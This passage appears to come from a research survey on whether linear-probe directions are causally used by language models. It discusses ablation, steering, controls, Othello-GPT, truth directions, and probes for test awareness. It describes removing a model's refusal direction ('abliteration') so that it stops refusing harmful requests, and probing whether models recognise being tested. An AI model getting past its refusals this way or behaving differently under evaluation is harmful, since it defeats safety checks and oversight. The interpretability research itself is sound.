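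Both tests also need a control, usually a random direction of equal size, because almost any change to an activation can disturb a model. Without this control, Sahoo and colleagues' steering between types of reasoning would have looked effective, but a quarter of their random directions did at least as well. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a clear difference. Of 116 prompts that a model had answered correctly, it still answered 113 correctly after the researchers ablated a random direction, but only 17 after they ablated the direction of the answer's own token. The paper treats this as a check on the method, not a discovery, since removing a word's direction should remove the word.

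A random direction is a weak control, however. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others, so a random direction in several thousand dimensions probably carries little that any layer uses. A direction for something related is a stricter control. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used both kinds. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice also misbehaved on unrelated questions, about 21% of the time. Ablating the direction for this behaviour, computed from the model itself, cut the rate to about 10%. A random ablation that damaged the text's coherence by a similar amount left the rate near 22%, and ablating a direction obtained with different training data did not remove the behaviour either. The model evidently depended on that particular direction, though about half of the misbehaviour remained without it.

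### Information that a model carries without needing it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks that a certain property could not help them solve, then probed for that property. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, both main verbs in every training pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. The researchers then froze the networks and trained probes on other sentences to distinguish past from present tense.

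The restriction barely changed the probes' accuracy. For one type of network, the probes were 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier model had learned from other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

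An artificial task gave a similar result. The networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probes did worse on smaller networks, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep irrelevant information.

This argument shows that training did not require the networks to use tense, but a network might still react to a present-tense sentence. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use directly by removing information from BERT just before it predicts a word. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property along another. So they trained a linear probe, projected out its directions, trained another on what remained, and continued until a new probe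 did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct, property removed (%) | Words correct, random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
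| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not predict how much a model uses a property. Across the six properties they tested, the rank correlation between the two had an absolute value of only 0.085. For example, probes found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not harm the model's performance.

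That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the properties rank in exactly the same order by accuracy lost as by number of directions removed, from grammatical relations down to the ends of phrases. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing any 738 directions leaves almost nothing. If we subtract the loss caused by removing random directions, the rank correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.6. With only six properties, neither correlation is strong evidence. The result for phrases does not depend on the correlation, and it is enough to show that a model can leave decodable information unused.

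Whether a model uses information also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, the model made slight use of the information about the end of a phrase. Removing that information cut accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions.

Decoding and use can also diverge during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* measured how sensitive the Pythia models' prediction loss was to changes along a probe's directions, compared with changes along a control probe's directions. For parts of speech, this sensitivity peaked early and then fell, while probe performance usually kept rising throughout training.

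In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features contributed to a probe's score on a prompt, to the model's next token, or to both. To do this, they replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation that splits the computation into many features, most of which are inactive at any one time. The table shows the effect of ablating each group of features in Gemma-2-2B.

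| Features ablated | Toxicity: probe score | Toxicity: next token changed | Truthfulness: probe score | Truthfulness: next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only behind the probe's score | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only behind the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues describe this as a clean separation between representing a concept and producing an output. The first two groups of features they ablated do behave very differently, but they selected the probe-only features for being absent from the trace of the next token, so the small effect on that token is partly a result of the selection. The shared features are evidence against a clean separation, because removing them nearly eliminated the truthfulness score and changed the next token in two thirds of cases. Much of what the truth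 probe detects therefore seems to lie in features that also affect the output.

### Board positions in Othello-GPT

Some of the best evidence that a model uses what a probe reads comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw each game only as a list of squares, such as "E3". After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

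Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the model's best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

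*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than the disc's colour. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. Colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't read from those two features alone. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with colour labels.

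They then steered the model by adding a probe's direction at every layer. For each of 1,000 positions, they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the moves it wrongly included or left out. Compared with no intervention, adding the direction that flips a disc reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the one that erases a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

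The result is convincing because flipping one disc makes certain moves legal and others illegal, and the model's predictions changed to match. Random disruption would be very unlikely to produce the right list of moves. According to Nanda and colleagues, Li and colleagues' edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, so the model could not have been relying on memorized training games.

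The board representation does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often found the legal moves before the layer where probes could recover the whole board. Steering still worked in these endgames, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, some of which don't need the full board.

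Later studies mostly support the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This adds more to the evidence that models encode the board than to the evidence that they use it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examined how well a probe could score using only who placed each disc, ignoring all flips. The linear colour probe scored below that level, so its accuracy can be explained without a representation of the current board. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe scored 92% of the way from that level to a perfect score.

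*MetaOthello* (2026) studied models trained on several versions of Othello with different rules. Adding the directions of a probe trained on one version changed the model's board for another version nearly as well as adding the matching probe's directions, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. A successful intervention therefore does not show that the researcher has found the exact direction the model uses.

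### Refusal and truth

Few tests on ordinary language models are as exact as checking against a list of legal moves. One of the best-known results comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed a direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The model largely stopped refusing harmful requests when they ablated that direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. Both interventions worked on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

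The word *single* in the title may be an overstatement. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) searched for directions by their effect on the output instead of by averaging. It found several independent directions that control refusal, so many directions can pass the same test, as in *MetaOthello*.

The evidence on truth is more mixed. Marks and Tegmark shifted the model's activations along the directions found by several probes for true and false statements. These shifts could make the model treat false statements as true, or true statements as false. The difference-of-means direction changed the model's judgements more than the directions from other probes, even though the probes transferred about equally well to new datasets.

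The best weights for reading a signal are not necessarily the best for changing it, as an example from Haufe and colleagues suggests. One sensor picks up a signal plus noise, and a second picks up only the same noise. Subtracting the second reading from the first cancels the noise, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. But when the signal rises by 1, the readings change by $(1, 0)$. Adding either $(1, 0)$ or $(0.5, -0.5)$ to the readings would raise the classifier's score by 1. A later layer that uses only the first entry would respond twice as strongly to $(1, 0)$, which is also the direction that the difference of means would give.

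Steering can also show differences between truth directions that look equally good as probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) identified a general truth direction and others for particular domains. Most of the domain-specific directions, when added, made models favour correct answers slightly more (by 0.05 on average), mainly by lowering the probability of the wrong answer. Adding the general direction made models less truthful. The paper suggests that a general direction may be enough for monitoring but not for controlling what a model says.

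*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe learns a different direction when the prompt includes an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct. For some factual tasks, the two directions were almost at right angles. A causal result obtained with one kind of prompt may therefore not hold for another.

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (November 2026), Ghosh reported a case where truth directions had little effect on models' answers. Ghosh told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction, as if the models had adopted the scholar's beliefs. But ablating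 the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%.

Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Correlation with the model's output is a better sign of use than accuracy on the researcher's labels, but even a very strong correlation can come from a by-product of the process that produces the answer.

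These results are consistent with Marks and Tegmark's finding that pushing activations along a truth direction can change a model's judgement. Ghosh showed that the scholar's answers mostly do not depend on that direction. Ghosh is confident about the persona's effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The scholar's answers may depend on some other feature, or the model may hold the relevant information in several forms and need only one of them.

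### When an intervention misleads

Ablating a probe's direction can also damage the features of a confound, because a probe can put weight on a confound that it does not need, as Kumar and colleagues proved. Their Theorem 3.2 covers the repeated projections that Elazar and colleagues used. If the probe uses both the concept and other features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot undo this. If the probe uses only the other features, the projection damages those and leaves the concept intact. Enough further projections can destroy everything in the activation.

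The imaginary model with activation $(c, 3f)$, where $c$ stands for being a test question and $f$ for the multiple-choice layout, shows how this can lead to a false conclusion. Removing the direction of its maximum-margin probe, $(1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$, gives

$$(c,\; 3f) \;\longrightarrow\; (c - f)\,(0.9,\; -0.3).$$

Both new entries depend on both features, which is the mixing the theorem describes. For every prompt like those in the training data, $c = f$, so the result is $(0, 0)$. Suppose the model gives a one-letter answer whenever the layout entry is positive, and never uses the concept entry. Ablating the "test" direction would stop it from giving one-letter answers to benchmark questions. A researcher might conclude that the model gives such answers because it recognises a test, although it responds only to the layout.

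The usual controls would not reveal the mistake. Removing a random direction would probably do much less damage than removing the probe's direction. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the true label back to the model, retrained its final step and checked whether performance recovered. Performance would recover here because the label also identifies the layout on these prompts. In experiments on real text, Kumar and colleagues found that projection harmed a classifier's performance on its main task more as the correlation between task and concept grew, until the classifier was guessing at random.

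Removing too much makes a property look more important than it is. So when behaviour survives an ablation, as it did for the phrase boundaries in BERT, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the property. But behaviour may also survive because the model stores the same information in several places.

When Li and colleagues edited the board in Othello-GPT's activations, they expected that later layers could still bring in the old board from activations the edit had not touched, so they edited each subsequent layer too. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing one layer had some effect but editing several worked better. It compares the activations to scratch paper that many layers read and write. Even if a probe can read the board at one layer, changing the board may require edits at several.

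Facts may be stored even more redundantly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that models recall facts through several paths, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If ablating one path has no effect, that doesn't show the path was unused. Training a new probe on the activations after the ablation is a useful check. If the new probe still finds the concept, the experiment has not yet tested how the model behaves without it.

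Positive results can also come from a route that the model does not normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) examined an intervention that copies the part of an activation along one direction from one prompt to another. Suppose that an activation has two entries, $(x, y)$. The entry $x$ is $1$ for prompt A and $-1$ for prompt B, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do respond to $y$, but it is $0$ for both prompts, so it plays no part in the model's usual behaviour. If we copy the part along the direction $(1, 1)$ from A to B, the activation for B changes as follows:

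$$(-1,\; 0) \;\longrightarrow\; (-1,\; 0) + (1,\; 1) = (0,\; 1).$$

The entry $y$ is now 1, so the output changes. The intervention has turned the difference in $x$ into a change in $y$ that would never have occurred otherwise, so the changed output doesn't show that the model uses this direction to tell A from B. Makelov and colleagues found effects of this kind in language models on two tasks, recalling facts and working out which name completes a sentence.

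In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept as correct. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The dispute is partly about which explanations to call illusions, and neither side shows that the intervention is useless.

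The example suggests a test. A researcher can split the direction into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, then copy only the part they read. In the example, this doesn't change the output, because $y$ is the same for both prompts. If the model used $y$ to distinguish the prompts, copying $y$ alone would change the output.

### What a working direction represents

Unlike a probe score, causal evidence shows that the information along a direction can affect what the model does, but it is weaker evidence of what that information is. Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, and models usually refuse the harmful ones. The direction could therefore represent that a request is harmful, that a refusal is coming, or both. Any of these would explain why ablating it stops refusals.

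Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by measuring both whether models refused a request and whether they judged it harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without changing their judgement of whether the request was harmful. Steering along a different direction led them to judge harmless requests harmful. If the researchers had measured only refusals, they could not have told whether the refusal direction represented refusal or harmfulness.

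The side effects of ablation are also easy to mislabel. "Abliteration" is the removal of the refusal direction from an open model. The post *what abliteration actually costs and why kl won't tell you* considers how to test whether this also makes models less truthful. One test question is what happens if you swallow gum, and the false answer, "it takes seven years to digest", is a more familiar phrase than the true one. If the modified model chose more false answers, the ablation might have made it less truthful or only more likely to choose familiar phrases.

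A direction can also affect several concepts, even if it looks specific to one when researchers only read from it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and split the activations of two models into simpler features. Most features predicted only one concept. But when the researchers steered along the best feature for a concept, they often changed other concepts too, which they would have missed if they had measured only the intended one.

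A direction may affect only some of the behaviours its label covers. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four models while they answered questionnaires about risk-taking and while they performed tasks that involved risk. Largely separate directions controlled the models' self-reports and their behaviour. A researcher who used only the questionnaires might have labelled a direction "risk-taking" even though it had little effect on the risks the model took.

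An intervention is stronger evidence for a probe's label when fewer other labels would predict the same change. If steering along a "being tested" direction makes a model refuse more requests, the cause could be awareness of a test, but it could also be general caution, a more formal tone or suspicion of the user. Far fewer alternatives could explain the result of flipping a disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, because the flip determines exactly which moves the model should then treat as legal.

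## Which controls can separate a concept from what travels with it?

Like the result of an intervention, a probe score is more convincing when rival explanations would have led to a different result. Several controls can test for these rivals without changing the model's activations. Each control tests only for particular rivals, so a probe can pass several and still read a confound that none of them covers.

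### What the words alone can predict

The simplest control is to train a second classifier on the same examples and labels as the probe, but without the activations. Its input is only the length of each text, how often each word occurs (a "bag of words") or a sentence embedding from another model. If this classifier scores close to chance, the features it uses probably can't explain the probe's score.

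*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to sort questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which divides tasks into six levels of thinking. The probes were 90% accurate, compared with 73% for a classifier based on word counts, 62% for one based on sentence embeddings, and 16.7% for guessing. The paper concludes that wording alone does not fully explain the probes' accuracy. This holds for the wording these two classifiers can detect, but word counts ignore word order, so set phrases could explain some of the 17-point gap between the probes and the word-count classifier.

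A strong text baseline weakens the evidence that a model represents a concept, but the model may still represent it. A classifier using word counts can distinguish French prompts from English ones almost perfectly, yet a model that always replies in the right language surely represents the prompt's language. Words often predict a concept because the concept affects which words people choose.

Bayes' theorem shows what the baseline does change. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the activations carry the concept, and $H$ a high probe score. Then

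$$\frac{P(C \mid H)}{P(\text{not } C \mid H)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(H \mid C)}{P(H \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

Suppose a high score is certain if $C$ is true. If only the concept predicts the label, a high score might have a probability of 5% when $C$ is false, so observing one multiplies the odds of $C$ by 20. If word counts also predict the label almost perfectly, a high score is nearly certain whether or not $C$ is true, so observing one hardly changes the odds.

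Two probes on the same model can also differ in how much they improve on text baselines. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked small models 784 factual questions and probed the activation just before each answer. One probe predicted whether the answer would be correct, and another predicted whether a model that did not answer correctly would refuse or make something up. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four baselines, which used features such as the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe beat its best baseline by at most 3 points, which is within the variation between test sets. The refusal probe beat its best baseline by 7.4 points, and by 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. Qwen's activations therefore seem to contain information about a coming refusal that the baselines miss, but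 little additional information about correctness.

These margins also depend on how well the researcher fits the baseline. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, simulated activations from two groups that differed only in a surface feature, then tested whether a probe beat a baseline. The test gave a false positive 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The extra features made the baseline harder to fit, which cut its accuracy from 65% to 57% and made the probe look better.

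### Probing the first layer

Researchers can also train the probe on the token vectors that enter the model. The average of these vectors over a prompt is much like a bag of words, because attention has not yet combined information from different tokens. If this probe does as well as one trained on a later layer, the later layer's score is no evidence that the model computed anything relevant.

Averaging over the tokens matters because, before the first attention layer, the vector at the last position depends only on the last token. If every prompt ends with the same token, a probe on that vector will perform at chance even when earlier words reveal the label. Higher accuracy at that position in later layers may then show only that attention has moved information about those words there.

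Even with averaging, higher probe accuracy in later layers does not show that the model computed the concept. Braun took texts that the models had presumably never seen in training, divided them into two groups by a surface feature and trained probes at every layer. On one dataset, probe accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points across layers, peaking in the middle of the network. A surface difference can therefore produce the pattern across layers that one might expect from a concept.

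### Predicting the suspected confound

When researchers suspect a particular confound, they can train a second probe to predict it from the same activations. For grammaticality, a likely confound is probability, because ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable and language models are trained to predict probabilities. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They then trained other probes to predict the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and these explained 51% to 73% of the variance in that probability.

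The activations contained information about probability that the grammar probes could have used, so the researchers also had to compare the probes' scores with the probabilities. The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.47, whereas a probe that used only probability should have had a correlation close to 1. Even a perfect grammar probe would show some correlation, because grammatical sentences are more probable on average. This control can only test for confounds that the researcher has thought to measure.

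A control task can measure how much accuracy a probe could gain from a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* assigned a random label to each position in the model's reasoning and gave that label to every activation from that position. A probe can predict these labels only by detecting the position.

### Matched pairs

The two examples in a matched pair differ in one respect and are otherwise as similar as possible. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) uses pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Both sentences have the same source and subject matter and nearly the same length, so none of these can explain a difference in probe scores.

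Li and Kim computed difference-of-means directions for 25 models from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested the directions on 67 sets of pairs, each covering a different kind of error. A direction succeeded on a set if it was at least five points more accurate than with shuffled labels. The smallest model succeeded on 13% of the sets and the best, Qwen3-14B, on 94%. Even in five of the best models, successful probes for English averaged only about 67% accuracy. With good controls, accuracy this low can still be better evidence that a model represents a concept than an uncontrolled score of 100%.

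Any difference that remains within a matched pair could explain the probe's accuracy. Here, the explanation could be the word "likes" itself or the lower probability of the ungrammatical sentence. Li and Kim addressed the first possibility by subtracting each token's average activation, so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising the word.

Matching may also leave a probe relying on the same cues in other data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used matched prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. On prompt types absent from the probes' training data, their AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text classifier's. On a separate collection without such pairs, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged many harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

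The work on lie detection used the same idea when it placed true and false answers after the same character's prompt.

### Crossed designs

A crossed design makes a suspected confound useless for predicting the label. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied whether activations show what a user's request calls for. Three yes-or-no questions sorted requests into eight classes: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, such as by making a booking. A language model wrote 210 groups of eight requests. Each group had one request from each class, all about the same scenario, so the scenario could not predict the class. The researchers kept each group together when splitting the data and reserved five of the 25 subject areas for testing.

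Probes on four models got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests, compared with 83% to 86% for classifiers that saw only the text. The text classifiers did this well partly because of how the researchers defined the labels. A request counts as changing the world only if it contains an explicit verb such as "book", so "find a hotel" does not count, even if the user intends to book one. The wording is therefore close to being the definition of this label rather than a confound. Half of the training data also came from other benchmarks, in which some classes were tied to particular sources.

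Sometimes a dataset lacks one of the combinations that a crossed design needs. Tests of a model's knowledge often combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after its training data ended. On such a test, a probe for correct answers can succeed by detecting which questions are about recent events. Kazei added 153 obscure questions about the past, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, and Qwen3-1.7B answered a third of them correctly. With these included, a probe that detected only whether a question was about recent events could do no better than labelling every answer wrong.

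Crossing a concept with one confounding factor does not control for other factors. If each combination comes from its own source, as in Devbunova's four groups of prompts, a probe can still do well by distinguishing the sources.

### Placebo contrasts

A placebo contrast applies the whole procedure to two groups that do not differ in the concept. If the probe still separates them, its success on the real groups may also come from a difference other than the concept.

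As a placebo test, Li and Kim probed the token just before each sentence became ungrammatical. By then, the sentence and its grammatical counterpart could already differ in wording, but neither contained an error. Probes at that token scored between 2.6 points below and 1.7 points above probes with shuffled labels, so differences before the error cannot explain Li and Kim's results. The test cannot rule out a confound that appears with the error, such as a sudden drop in probability.

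Wang and colleagues tested their grammar probes on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one sentence describes a more plausible event than the other. The probes were less accurate than sentence probability at identifying the more plausible sentence, although they had been more accurate at identifying grammatical sentences. A probe that tracked only probability would not show this reversal.

A placebo group can also be random, as long as it matches the real group in other ways. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of word categories, replaced each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and type. It also shuffled the labels among tokens that matched on these properties, which preserved any link between the labels and properties such as word length.

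Placebos are especially important when testing for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe that separates seen from unseen texts might be detecting the model's memory or other differences between the texts. Braun found that a classifier with no access to the model was about 86% accurate on WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia text from before and after the models' training data ended. A high probe score on that dataset is therefore no evidence of memory. The classifier performed at chance when the training and held-out texts came from the same collection.

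The best test used a model whose developers had added a random part of a benchmark to its training data, repeating the questions either 7 or 50 times. Because the choice was random, the only systematic difference between these questions and the rest was that the model had seen them. Braun examined how the probe's accuracy changed across layers and subtracted the pattern found in a placebo split of unseen questions. One of four comparisons was significant ($p = 0.0075$), but it was for the questions repeated 7 times, not 50. The placebo result also depended on the random split, and over eight splits it varied more than the probe's result did under shuffled labels. When Braun included this variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745. The study leaves open whether models have a direction for familiar text.

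### Transfer tests

A transfer test can exclude confounds that occur only in the training data. The grammar probes from Wang and colleagues were trained only on artificial errors in English, but they also worked on errors that linguists had constructed. In six other languages, their AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.83, and never lower than that of sentence probability. The probes had evidently learned to detect more than randomly inserted words.

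A confound that occurs in both datasets can still explain successful transfer. For example, ungrammatical sentences usually sound odd, and so do implausible ones. Li and Kim found that grammar directions succeeded on 11% of datasets about properties such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of other grammar datasets. To test whether the overlap mattered, they removed from each grammar direction its component along a direction for one or more of these other properties. The results hardly changed. When they instead removed the average of 26 other grammar directions, the probes fell to chance, so the method could destroy the signal. This control works here because the grammar and plausibility data are separate. If a confound and a label always coincide, as in Sahoo and colleagues' data, removing one also removes the other.

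Li and Kim also tested grammar probes on sentences that all describe something implausible. If the probes detected only whether a sentence sounds odd, they should have failed, because all of these sentences sound odd. The probes' accuracy was only 1.06 points lower on average than on plausible sentences.

### Cues that point the wrong way

Researchers can also build examples in which the suspected confound predicts the wrong label. Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences paired with probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would learn the opposite of the usual pattern and should do badly on ordinary sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, which is strong evidence that the probes did not depend on probability.

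Choo and colleagues put misleading cues in the test data instead. One of their 220 requests asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests the model needs to check a live inventory, but the request itself gives the number. The probes got all three labels right for 58% to 62% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers.

The probes therefore use something that these text classifiers miss. But the probes' accuracy fell by more than 30 points compared with the main test, so they probably rely partly on wording too. The test was also milder than it looks, because the text classifiers still got the targeted label right for about 62% of the requests. A classifier that followed the misleading cues would get that label wrong nearly every time. Text classifiers may not have learned to use the wording that looks misleading to a person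 or a language model.

### One concept, 36 wordings

Researchers choose the prompts that define a concept. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this choice matters when the concept is awareness of being tested. Researchers often compute a difference-of-means direction from prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use, then score how well it separates other prompts. Some have compared these scores across models to find out whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

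Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, which make 36 pairs, and put exactly the same tasks after each. The score was the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer:

$$S = \max_\ell \left|\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\right|.$$

The table shows scores for four Qwen2.5 models. In all three rows, the test prompt describes a trial monitored by supervisors, and only the description of ordinary use differs.

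| Ordinary use described as | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. This range includes both the positive trend Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 and the negative one Manek reported in 2026. With four models, a large correlation can arise by chance, so Noël also computed the trends on separate halves of the test prompts. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.776, so the differences between wordings are mostly not noise.

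Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37.

Consistent differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Much more came from the fact that different wordings ranked the models differently. Noël used a formula from the theory of educational and psychological testing to calculate how reliably $k$ wordings and $n$ blocks of test prompts would rank models:

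$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + E}, \qquad E = \frac{V_{\text{wording}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}.$$

Here $R$ is the reliability, $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, and $E$ is the error. In $E$, $V_{\text{wording}}$ and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ measure how much the differences between models depend on the wording and on the test prompts, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remainder. $R = 1$ would mean a perfectly reliable ranking. Adding test prompts shrinks only the last two terms of $E$, but $V_{\text{wording}}$ is 13.4 times as large as $V_{\text{prompt}}$. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018, and unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, it would take about nine wordings to reach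 the conventional standard of 0.80.

The test prompts also contain a very strong surface cue. They come from the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used, where ranking prompts by length gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Noël's bag-of-words classifier reached 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" in the tests and "write" in the user requests, so the baselines Nguyen and colleagues chose missed this cue. The result doesn't show that word counts beat the probe, because the classifier was trained on labelled prompts from the dataset and the directions were not.

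### Floors for the best layer

A probe whose scores are unrelated to the labels should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but choosing the best layer raises it. With 200 test prompts of each kind, the AUROC at one layer will typically be about 0.02 away from 0.5, and the largest distance among ten independent layers will typically be about 0.05. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the inflation depends on how similar they are. For the scores from Chaudhary and colleagues, Noël estimates that choosing the best layer accounts for about 30% of the typical value. Subtracting this inflation lowered their correlation with model size only slightly, from 0.600 to 0.561.

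A permuted-label floor accounts for this inflation and for the differences between the test prompts. Manek's direction is the average difference between two activations, $a_i$ and $b_i$, over 204 questions, where only the answer letter differs within each pair. Noël reversed a random selection of these differences,

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1,$$

and scored the result in the same way as the original, including the choice of the best layer. The permuted directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Noël tested four models with two prompt formats, and no model scored at least two standard deviations above its floor with both. The floor is high because the test prompts and user requests differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them to some extent.

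This control can be too strict when the pairs are very consistent. Suppose every difference equals $\mu + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu$ is the concept's direction and $\varepsilon_i$ is small. After random reversals, the average is still mostly a multiple of $\mu$, though it is shorter and may point the other way. Neither change affects the score $S$, so the floor would be almost as high as the real score. Manek's pairs vary enough to avoid most of this problem, since the difference from a single question has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. In Noël's own prompts the cosine is 0.9925, so floors for those directions are harder to interpret.

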